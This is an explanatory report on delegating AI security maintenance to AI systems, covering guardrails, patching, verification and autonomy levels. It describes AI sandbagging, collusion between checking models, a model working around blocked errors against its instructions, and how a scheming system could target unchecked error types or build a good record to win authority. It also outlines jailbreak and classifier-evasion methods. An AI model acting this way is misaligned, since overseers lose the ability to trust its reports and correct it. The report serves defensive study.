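# Which parts of AI security maintenance can safely be handed to AI systems

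## The safeguards around AI systems and the five stages of maintaining them

AI security maintenance is the work of keeping the safeguards around AI systems effective. A safeguard is anything that limits harm from or to an AI system, such as a filter on what users may ask, a monitor on what the system does, a permission rule, or a fix to the underlying software. Companies put safeguards in place when they release a model, the trained program behind a chatbot or a coding assistant. They have to keep updating these safeguards because attackers find ways around them and because the models and their uses change. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI systems now do some of it, and companies have to decide which parts they can safely hand over.

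### The layers around a deployed model

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how its members layer several, so that more than one must fail before harm occurs.

The innermost layer is the model's own training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further on examples of good behaviour, such as refusing a request for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what this training taught it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some simple methods, such as writing the request in Morse code or splitting it into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations.

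A guardrail is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step version. A classifier that uses very little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them.

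An attacker has to get past both the refusal training and the guardrail. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the main model still produces harmful content. If the model refused nine attempts in ten, and the guardrail independently stopped nine in ten of the rest, one attempt in a hundred would succeed. Real layers are not independent, because a disguise that works on one often works on the other, so the true success rate is probably higher.

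Many models now work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents read web pages and emails written by strangers, who can plant instructions in them, an attack called prompt injection. Monitors check what an agent does for signs of trouble. Meta's AlignmentCheck, for instance, scans an agent's written reasoning for signs that planted text has diverted it from the user's request.

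Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage when the other layers fail. A permission rule might require a person's approval before an agent runs code. A sandbox is a closed environment, for example one without access to the internet or to files outside a single folder.

An AI system and its guardrail run on ordinary software: operating systems, web servers, and the shared components that programmers build on. A typical component is curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. An intruder who gets in through a flaw in this software may never encounter the guardrail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a software vulnerability as a flaw in a program's design or code that someone can exploit to compromise its security or function. A patch is a code change meant to remove a vulnerability. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities normally get a numbered entry,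 called a CVE, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue.

### Why each layer decays

A safeguard can stay exactly as its makers left it and still get worse.

Refusal training becomes less effective over time because attackers keep looking for new jailbreaks, and developers can train a model against a jailbreak only once they have examples of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one public effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. According to an earlier update in the same series, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, a safeguard that blocked about 93% of them would still fail that often.

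Guardrails face both new disguises for familiar harmful requests and new kinds of harm. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) discusses the guardrail that the security company Sangfor sells to businesses. Attackers sometimes put a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. Other requests use ordinary wording but involve a new kind of harm. For example, a bank might notice that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling, a subject its training never covered. These requests don't look like attacks, so a filter tuned to the look of attacks will miss them.

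Anthropic's guardrail became outdated as testers found new ways to disguise harmful content. It judged prompts and answers separately, and testers got past it by breaking a harmful question into harmless-looking fragments, or by having the model answer in code words that made sense only next to the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that judges each answer together with its question. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old version and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. That is less than half the rate, though a rate based on only two vulnerabilities is uncertain.

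Retraining a guardrail on a new threat can lower its accuracy on threats it already handles. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) discusses this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting. Updating the model can also disrupt its monitors. Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that work on the numbers inside a model as it runs, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version.

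Permissions go out of date when people give a model new work. A ban on internet access suits an assistant that summarises documents. If the company then wants it to book travel, somebody has to allow internet access and review every earlier judgement about the worst the assistant could do. Use has already shifted a long way towards such tasks, as reflected in the focus on agents in the November draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026).

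Ordinary software may need a patch even when its code has not changed, because someone has found a flaw that was there all along. Once the patch is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was, and use it against everyone who has not yet updated. Greig (2026) reported in *The Record* that Google's threat researchers think attackers may be using AI to do this.

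### The five stages

Maintenance at any layer passes through five stages. The unit of work is usually a patch or a rule. A rule is one piece of a safeguard's logic, which can be a pattern to match, a policy text, or a set of training examples for a guardrail.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who traditionally does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat discovery | Live traffic, attack exercises, customer complaints, outside reports | A confirmed threat, with examples | Security analysts, red teams, outside researchers |
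| Drafting | The confirmed threat | A candidate rule or patch | Annotators and engineers; for a patch, the program's developers |
| Testing | The candidate | A decision to release it or send it back | Test engineers, reviewers, red teams |
| Deployment | The approved update | An update at work in the live system | Operations engineers |
| Retirement | Live rules, with a record of what each one catches and costs | Rules removed, merged or kept | The engineers responsible for the rule set |

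A hypothetical example shows how the stages connect. Suppose attackers stop asking a model outright for forbidden instructions and instead ask it to complete the minutes of an imaginary committee meeting, where the members agree, item by item, on how to carry them out.

A member of the company's red team, the people it pays to attack its own systems, sees the trick on a forum and confirms that it works. An analyst then searches recent traffic, finds thirty real conversations of the same kind and describes what they have in common. The finished rule depends on this material, so if all thirty examples concern explosives, it may cover only explosives.

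Annotators then write several hundred more examples. Half of them are harmless, because a guardrail trained only on harmful meeting minutes may block meeting minutes in general. An engineer retrains the guardrail on the whole set.

Colleagues who had no part in the drafting then test the updated guardrail. They try disguised requests that the annotators kept out of the training set, older attacks in case it no longer catches them, and a sample of ordinary office work. The company has already set a release gate, the test an update must pass before it goes live. To pass, the guardrail might have to catch at least 85 of 100 disguised requests, do no worse than before on the older attacks, and block at most one harmless request in a thousand.

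After the update passes, operations engineers first run it in shadow mode, where it records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. They find in the log that it would have blocked a town council's genuine minutes about a chemical spill. They send the rule back to be corrected, test it again, and release it to a small share of users, then to everyone, keeping the old version ready in case of trouble.

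Eight months later the company releases a new main model that refuses such requests without the rule's help. The rule now catches almost no attacks and still blocks a few honest secretaries every day. Somebody has to decide whether to remove it, but the record doesn't show whether the rule is useless or is the reason attackers gave up on the trick.

A software patch goes through the same stages with different people. CSET divides that work into discovery, patching and exploitation. Defenders also use exploitation as part of testing, repeating the attack on the patched program to see whether it still works.

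### Misses and false alarms

A safeguard can miss a real threat or raise a false alarm. Recall is the share of real threats that it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are for real threats. Suppose the guardrail in the example screens 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the engineers can choose between two settings.

| | Sensitive setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
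| Attacks caught | 90 | 60 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 999 | 50 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 8% | 55% |

The sensitive setting blocks only 1% of harmless requests, but about eleven of every twelve alarms are triggered by innocent users because attacks are so rare that even 1% of harmless requests outnumbers them. The better setting depends on how much harm a missed attack could cause. A company might accept the 999 false alarms if a single miss could help someone build a weapon, but would be unlikely to accept them to keep a shopping assistant polite.

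Too many false alarms can make a guardrail impractical for a company to run. An earlier version of Anthropic's guardrail refused 0.38% of real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this rate, together with the computing it required, limited its use. Their new system flagged 0.05% in shadow mode. Most of those flags are probably false alarms, since attacks make up so little of ordinary traffic.

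Precision is much easier to check than recall. A reviewer can go through a sample of alarms and count the real ones. Measuring recall requires knowing how many attacks got through, and a missed attack raises no alarm. From the alarms alone, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether a guardrail is slowly losing recall or facing fewer attacks. Any search for vulnerabilities has the same problem, since nobody has a list of the flaws it missed.

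### Securing AI, and using AI for security

"AI security" can mean securing AI systems or using AI to defend computer systems of every kind. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 lists the two separately. Updating a chatbot's guardrail is an example of the first, and having a model look for flaws in a bank's payment software is an example of the second.

This report is about the safeguards around AI systems, but much of the measured evidence comes from AI working on ordinary software, where results are easier to score. An engineer can see whether an input crashes a program and try the same input again after the patch. Even then, as CSET points out, a failed attack does not prove that the program is secure. These results apply almost directly to the software underneath an AI system, because it is the same kind of code. They are a weaker guide to guardrails, because whether a request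 is harmful often depends on who is asking and why, which cannot be checked as simply as a crash.

### More threats than people can process

The number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Hendrix and Faler (2026) add in *Bugmageddon?* that AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google data reported by Greig.

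The people who process these reports have not kept up. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVEs so that defenders know what to fix first. They handled nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not clear their backlog. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now concentrates on the most critical ones while it develops automated systems.

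Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, describes the same problem for those who receive reports. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he writes that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. Better tools for the people who send reports can therefore make the queue longer. Guardrail teams are in a similar position. Under Sangfor's manual process, a new threat took from a few days to a couple of weeks to handle, and the staff could absorb three or four a month, while new variants appeared daily. Working faster can also be risky. Hendrix and Faler list outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others, as a sign that rushed patches are breaking things.

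AI systems already do part of this work. Sangfor now updates its guardrail mainly with a group of AI agents. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that searches weekly or monthly for newly published collections of jailbreaks and adds them to its knowledge bases without human involvement. It chooses collections by popularity, as a rough proxy for quality. A popular collection can still contain errors, and no one has to review it before the guardrail uses it.

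## What makes a task safe to hand over

A task is safe to hand over to an AI system when the expected harm from mistakes, given the checks around the task, is small enough to accept. For example, a guardrail that updates itself from popular jailbreak collections might work well for years, but whether a company should allow this depends on how good the model is, what a bad update would do, and how soon anyone would notice. The same model can therefore be safe for one task and unsafe for another, and a company can make a task safer by adding a check without changing the model.

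*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also starts from the task. If people can easily verify a result, they need little trust in whoever produced it. If they can't reverse the effects, they should grant less authority. Four conditions cover most of what matters in security maintenance: checking the result takes less effort than producing it, the check doesn't depend on the system that did the work, someone can undo a mistake, and failures are obvious.

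### Checking costs less than doing

Some software flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic had the model Claude Opus 4.6 search open-source programs for memory-corruption bugs, which make a program read or write memory it should not touch. It found one in CGIF, a library for GIF images, whose programmers had assumed that compressed data would never be larger than the original. To find the bug, Claude had to understand how the compression algorithm could break that assumption. It then built a test case that did so, and confirming the bug took little more than running that test case.

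The researchers chose memory corruption because it is easy to confirm. The program often crashes, and standard tools detect many of the cases where it doesn't. A crash doesn't show how dangerous a bug is, so human researchers examined each finding in the first round before reporting it.

Logic errors are harder to check because the program keeps running. If a billing system lets one customer open another customer's invoices, a reviewer has to know who should see which invoice before calling it a flaw. Guardrail decisions often need the same kind of knowledge. A claim that a program has no flaws left is even harder to check, because failed attacks don't prove it.

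According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), computing power keeps driving down the cost of automating work, but verifying that work is expensive because it depends on scarce experts and slow feedback. Companies therefore have a growing incentive to use work that nobody has verified.

### The check is independent

Checking whether a program crashes takes little effort. The result is also independent of the AI system's report, provided that the same system didn't set up the test machine.

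Companies often use a second model to review the first one's work, which is a much less independent check. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

Shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

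Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. In the example, the rate of shared errors could be as high as 5%, if the first model made every mistake the second made. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for the text answers of 15 openly available models, it would be 2.1%, four times the rate for independent errors. A correlated error is a mistake that the author and checker both make because they are alike, and it requires no bad intent.

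Choosing a checker from a different model family did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested probes that judge whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared error only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared error rose slightly. Each checker's accuracy mattered more than its family. More accurate models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated.

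A second model can still help find errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%, which still left over 40% of the errors undetected. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using a different model. Some of the records behind the experiment are also unverified.

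### Mistakes are reversible

SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives the example of an AI agent that removes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. If the agent deletes a genuine message, the message may be gone for good. If it moves suspicious messages to a quarantine folder instead, an administrator can restore any genuine ones. The agent makes the same number of mistakes with quarantine, but they do less damage.

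Other mistakes do irreversible harm. If a weakened guardrail lets dangerous instructions through overnight, the company can't take them back, even though restoring the previous guardrail takes only minutes. Attackers also keep whatever they learned from a faulty patch after the company withdraws it.

### Failures show themselves

Being able to restore the old version of a guardrail is of little use if nobody knows that the new one is worse. If an update makes the guardrail block every request that mentions chemistry, students and teachers will complain within hours. But nobody will complain if it starts to miss one in ten of the attacks it used to catch, because the attackers have no reason to and the people they harm may never learn how it happened.

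Gorbett and colleagues show the same difference on a small scale. They asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, for instance one claim that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is more. If a model accepts both, it has contradicted itself, and anyone can tell it made a mistake without knowing which number is larger. If it accepts only the false claim, it is consistent, and a check for contradictions can't distinguish it from a model that is right. A model trained to answer such pairs consistently rarely contradicts itself, so the check misses nearly all its remaining errors.

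### Estimating the loss

A simple formula brings the conditions together:

Expected loss = chance of error × (chance it is caught × loss if caught + chance it is missed × loss if missed)

Cheap, independent checks make it more likely that someone catches an error. So do failures that show themselves. Reversibility reduces the loss.

The table applies the formula to two tasks, using invented numbers. In the first, an AI system reports that an input crashes a program, and an engineer reruns the input to check. An error is a report of a crash that doesn't happen. In the second, an AI system deletes a guardrail rule that looks useless. An error is the deletion of a rule that was still stopping attacks.

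| | Crash report | Deleting a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 30% | 2% |
| Chance it is caught | 99% | 20% |
| Loss if caught | $5 | $2,000 |
| Loss if missed | $800 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss | 0.30 × (0.99 × $5 + 0.01 × $800) = about $4 | 0.02 × (0.20 × $2,000 + 0.80 × $500,000) = about $8,000 |

The system is wrong fifteen times as often about crashes, yet each deletion has about two thousand times the expected loss.

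A better model that made half as many mistaken deletions would reduce the expected loss to about $4,000. The company could reduce it more by keeping the old model and running each rule in shadow mode for three months before deleting it. If the shadow-mode log let engineers catch 90% of the mistakes, but each one they caught still cost $5,000 because some attacks got through in the meantime, the expected loss would be $1,090.

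Real numbers are harder to get. A company can only count the errors that someone eventually found, so it tends to underestimate its error rate where failures are silent. Expected loss also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $8 billion has the same expected loss as the deletion in the table, but few companies could survive losing that much.

### Judging the output and judging the process

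A reader can judge a physics textbook's accuracy by checking its equations or by finding out who wrote it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls the first approach output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. He draws the distinction in an essay on whether AI systems can safely automate alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

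An engineer can evaluate the output, such as a software patch, by rerunning the original attack and the program's other tests. The engineer can also evaluate the process by looking at how the model did on similar patches or reading the reasoning it wrote while working. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Process evidence matters more where the output is hard to judge, because people then have to infer how the system will behave from cases they could check.

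Carlsmith argues that work is easiest to delegate when people can evaluate it by experiment or by formal methods, such as computer-checkable proofs. He contrasts this with conceptual work such as philosophy, where people can only think and argue, and have often disagreed for centuries. He worries less about evaluating work in cybersecurity than in the conceptual parts of alignment research.

Some security maintenance tasks, such as reproducing a crash, are experiments with a clear result. Writing a policy on which chemistry questions a guardrail should block is closer to an argument, because experts can disagree about how much a given answer would help an attacker. Engineers can measure whether the guardrail follows the policy, but that doesn't show whether the policy blocks the right questions.

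Process evaluation is also harder with AI systems than with people. Carlsmith points out that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but may have less for an AI system. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what they do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this decline and several others. Carlsmith argues that if a company can't rule out deliberate sabotage by looking at the process, its checks on the output have to compensate.

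### Setting authority for each action

Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues in *Cybersecurity AI* that security vendors, who often call their tools autonomous, are confusing automation with autonomy. An automated tool carries out steps that its designers set in advance, while an autonomous one adapts to situations they didn't foresee. His scale runs from level 0, where there are no tools, to level 5, where tools need no human help under any conditions. In mid-2025 he placed the most advanced tools at levels 3 and 4. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those rankings may be out of date.

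His main example is XBOW, an AI tool that topped a leaderboard for reporting vulnerabilities. Its maker said it needed no human input, but the company's security team reviewed its reports before submitting them. Other software checked its findings, for instance by opening a web page in a browser to see whether an attack worked. A customer who took the word "autonomous" literally might remove the human reviewers who helped produce those results.

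The Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, divides an agent's actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and sets a level of autonomy for each. A single level for a whole tool wouldn't show which of its actions need a person's approval. The phishing example comes from the matrix, which has one row for each workflow where mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. The table below gives the matrix's five levels, with hypothetical examples from guardrail maintenance.

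| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work | Setting the release gate |
| Advisory | The AI system recommends and a person acts | Suggesting rules to retire |
| Supervised | The AI system acts after a person approves | Deleting a rule |
| Conditional | The AI system acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions | Releasing a tested update to 1% of users |
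| Independent | The AI system acts alone and a person audits it later | Reading traffic logs |

SANS explains that the biggest increase in authority comes between the supervised and conditional levels, because a conditional system can act without asking each time. A company chooses a level by comparing how much damage a mistake could do with how quickly someone could reverse it. In one sample row of the matrix, an AI system can switch off firewall rules unused for 90 days, but an engineer must approve each permanent deletion. An agent can earn more authority through a good record. Every grant of authority expires on a set date, and a significant change to the model is a reason to reconsider the grant early.

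The matrix covers reversibility well but is less useful for judging whether the person who approves an action can tell a good one from a bad one. An engineer who approves 200 deletions a day from summaries written by the AI system is mostly checking the summaries, so the approval is not an independent check.

### AI systems with unwanted aims

Economists call it a "principal-agent problem" when someone delegates work to a person with different interests, who may hide information or do the job badly on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they note that in controlled experiments some models have deliberately underperformed and some have recognised when people were testing them.

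The matrix is a better defence against accidents than against an AI system with aims of its own. Suppose errors come in twenty equally common types, and a company's checks catch every error of nineteen types and none of the twentieth. If the system's errors are accidental, 5% of them get through. If it is trying to do damage, it can make only errors of the twentieth type, which raises the chance of a missed error in the formula to 100% with the same checks. The system could also wait for a case where the loss would be largest.

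A good record is weaker evidence that a task is safe to hand over than firm limits on the system's permissions. The record shows that the system has made few visible mistakes in the situations it has met so far, but a system that wanted more authority would have a reason to build up the same record. Limits are more dependable because a system that has no way to delete rules can't delete them, whatever its aims.

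Carlsmith considers whether people could get useful work from AI systems that might be scheming, or secretly working to gain power. He thinks they would need checks that remain reliable even if the systems attempt sabotage, and ways to make the systems work at full ability. They would also have to prevent other harms, such as a system copying itself to outside computers. He regards using such systems as a dangerous, temporary measure. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, so companies may be preparing for a problem they don't yet have, but they would still need to prepare before handing over work whose failures they can't detect.

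### Comparison with human maintainers

Human maintainers also make mistakes, so it would be unreasonable to expect AI systems to make none. Some of the flaws Carlini and colleagues reported had gone undetected for decades, even though people had been testing the programs with automated tools for years. People also get tired, and Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee before fatigue makes the oversight unreliable. A company that requires human review of everything may end up with reviewers who approve whatever they see.

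An AI system should be compared with a human doing the same task, and the comparison has to include how well each one's work is checked. Suppose a human engineer wrongly deletes 4% of rules, twice the AI system's rate in the earlier example. Colleagues catch 70% of these mistakes because they can ask for the engineer's reasons and know where this engineer tends to go wrong. With the same losses as before, the expected loss is about $6,100 per deletion for the engineer and about $8,000 for the AI system. The engineer is therefore the safer choice until the company finds a better way to check the AI system's deletions.

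Scale also affects whether a task is safe to hand over. One model that looks after all the rules can repeat a single misjudgement across the whole set before anyone notices, whereas ten engineers who each look after a tenth of them will probably make different mistakes.

When failures are silent, a company may not know how well its own staff perform. It can't show that an AI system misses fewer attacks than its analysts if it has never measured how many the analysts miss. To find out, it could plant the same known flaws for both and count how many each finds.

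## Sandbagging, collusion and quiet degradation

The number of planted flaws an AI system finds is a measure of its ability only if it is trying to find them. If it reports 12 of 20, it may have missed the other eight, or noticed some of them and not reported them. Better tools might help a system that missed flaws, but not one that is withholding them.

Sandbagging is when an AI system deliberately performs below its ability. Collusion is when two systems that are supposed to check each other cooperate against the people relying on them. Quiet degradation is when protection weakens without anyone noticing, which can happen without bad intent. All three are easy to miss or mistake for ordinary error.

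### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability while appearing to try. A model that can't find a flaw under any conditions isn't sandbagging, because it lacks the ability. Neither is a model with a poor prompt. It may have the ability but lack the instructions or tools to use it, and a better prompt will improve its results. A model that openly refuses isn't sandbagging either, because it doesn't appear to try, so people know the work hasn't been done.

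Refusals can look like inability to someone who sees only a test score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, includes a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. The difference is 16 questions. Astra might have got some of them wrong if it had answered them fully, so 90% is an upper limit on what it would have scored. A deliberately wrong answer would count as an ordinary mistake in both scores.

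It isn't obvious what "deliberately" means for a model. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* classes a harmful action as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the system knew it was going against the user's intent and went ahead. Investigators can't directly observe what the system knew, so they look for a simple motive that explains its behaviour across many situations. For example, inability would be a poor explanation if a model found fewer flaws whenever the results could lead to restrictions on it, even though the programs were equally hard to search.

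Much of the research on sandbagging concerns tests of dangerous abilities, where a falsely low score could lead a company to release a model with too few safeguards. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, an essay from Redwood Research, extends this concern to safety and security work, including monitoring other models. A sandbagging maintainer could leave a flaw in place by not reporting it.

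### Collusion

Collusion is two or more AI systems, or copies of one, acting together against the people relying on them to check each other. Suppose one model writes a patch that doesn't limit the length of an input, and another approves it. The company ends up with the same faulty patch whether the models colluded or made a correlated error. It was a correlated error if both overlooked the missing limit, and collusion if the reviewer noticed it but approved the patch to help the author get it through.

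*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) uses the related term "secret collusion" for agents that work together towards something their operator never approved and hide it. Agents that openly divide up a job are just cooperating.

### Quiet degradation

Quiet degradation is a gradual loss of protection that no single check detects. A sudden failure is easier to notice. For example, if a faulty update stops a guardrail from blocking anything, the guardrail's daily count of blocked requests drops to zero.

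A company may also weaken a safeguard on purpose, for example to reduce false alarms. It can reverse this trade-off, but if it doesn't announce the change, outsiders can take it for a fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally described special safeguards on requests related to developing advanced language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement explained the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but left these out. A programmer who had read only the announcement could have mistaken an intended limit for a decline in the model. Anthropic later brought these safeguards into line with the others.

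The table shows what each risk looks like from outside and what would help to tell it from a more innocent explanation.

| Risk | What people see | Innocent explanation | Observation that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | Plausible but weak work, such as a search that finds few flaws | The task is too hard or the prompt is poor | Results depend on what they will be used for, even when the difficulty stays the same |
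| Collusion | The reviewer approves faulty work | Author and reviewer have the same blind spot | The reviewer catches the same fault in work from an unrelated source |
| Quiet degradation | Steady test scores and few alarms | The safeguard works and attacks are rare | New attacks get through more often than new attacks did at release |

None of these observations is conclusive, and some cases are hard to classify even with good evidence.

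### Borderline cases

Suppose training rewarded a model for short answers, and it now stops looking for flaws after reading 40 of a program's 100 files. If it has only learned to stop at about that length, it has a bad habit that a clearer instruction may fix. If it reports that it read 40 files, it isn't pretending to have finished. But if it knows that 60 files remain and reports a complete search, it is sandbagging, even though the reward for brevity led it to do so.

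The essay on warning shots describes a real case of this kind. Researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to make a small change to a software library, but existing errors in the library blocked the change. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by working around the block instead of fixing the errors. Its written reasoning included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work. It took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors. When the researchers described the situation as someone else's, it never recommended leaving the errors alone. These results suggest that the model was avoiding effort rather than misunderstanding the task.

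The researchers then let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It didn't choose a narrower review more often after taking the shortcut. They concluded that the model was lazy, but found no substantial evidence that it was working against its users. Kimi's behaviour was therefore deliberate, as the definition of sandbagging requires, but there was no sign that it was trying to hide it. The researchers warn that they could easily be wrong, since the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

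Another hard case involves two copies of a model that approve each other's work without communicating. They may miss the same faults or be biased towards work that looks like their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines how a model's judgement of the same action changes when the context implies that the model took it. It also cites earlier work in which models corrected errors from outside sources but not identical errors in their own output. A copy that catches a fault only in work unlike its own can therefore recognise the fault, but may be biased rather than colluding. It would be collusion if each copy recognised the fault and let it through because it expected the other to do the same. They wouldn't need to exchange messages, because each could predict the other's choice from its own.

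A guardrail can also degrade quietly without anyone changing it. Attackers change their methods, and the guardrail becomes less effective but still passes its old test. If the engineers know that the test is out of date and decide in writing to put off replacing it, the company has made a trade-off, though customers who rely on the guardrail may not know about it.

OpenAI has retired two of its tests for prompt injection because recent models score too close to the maximum. On one of its current tests, Astra resists 99.99% of attacks. A test like that can still reveal a new weakness to old attacks, but it provides little evidence about attacks its designers didn't think of. For its tests of known jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from a model whose attacks OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes it harder for Astra to do well just by having seen similar attacks.

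A safeguard can also get worse because the model it monitors has changed. Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes writes none, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has less evidence. OpenAI found the decline by running the same monitoring tests on both models. If it had only counted alarms, it might have concluded that the model was behaving better when the monitor was catching less.

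### Models trained to underperform

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their collaborators, tested how well people can detect sandbagging by setting two teams of three or four people against each other. A red team prepared five models, training two to underperform under certain conditions and leaving the other three benign. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make innocent models look suspicious. A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers, using tests that included science questions, programming and security exercises.

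In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes on their internal activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, suspecting all three benign models and clearing Cedar, a sandbagger that underperformed on most of the tests. Cedar's wrong answers looked natural because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model.

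The blue team's expectations led it to misjudge Yew, one of the five suspect models. Yew was a copy of the trusted model the team had for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The team expected more from a larger model and put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%.

The probes were more useful. They gave a strong signal on Cedar across many tests, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on it. They also gave false alarms on harmless habits such as double negatives.

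In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test question and looked for unusually large improvements. This exposed Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one of the benign models. But the team now wrongly cleared the other sandbagger, Oak, and finished with two out of five correct, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

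Oak matters most for security maintenance because it underperformed only on the security exercises. Training it on examples of reasoning and ordinary programming made no difference to its security results. The blue team ran out of time to try a security example, but when the researchers tried one after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. A company that checks models on general programming could therefore miss one that holds back only on security.

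Training on the right task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but some benign models also improved, one of them by 10 points on science questions. A large improvement therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the task in question. A maintenance team could train a model on known flaws and their correct patches. Such training would be harder for open-ended work where nobody has a correct example.

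The experiment has important limits. The sandbaggers had no known goals of their own, and because they were trained directly to sandbag, they didn't need to reason about it in writing. Models that sandbag for their own reasons might reveal more in their reasoning, or might resist retraining. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, and one game isn't enough to establish how often a method succeeds. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and wrongly accused no benign models, so the result depends heavily on how hard the red team tries.

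### Models told to underperform

Newer detection studies often instruct a model to do badly, which is easier than training it to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test from forensic psychology for people who may be faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and will score 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 tries. A person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

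The small models in the study didn't show this pattern when told to underperform. They favoured certain answer positions instead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up, reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F about 58% of the time. An evaluator could look for such a preference, but a more capable model might not show one. A score below chance would be strong evidence of sandbagging, but evaluators can conclude very little from a score above chance.

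Asking a model directly whether it sandbags isn't reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes putting 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models, including Cedar and Oak. One ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave falsely incriminating answers to six of them, and a larger model from the same family did so on three. Three other ordinary models gave none.

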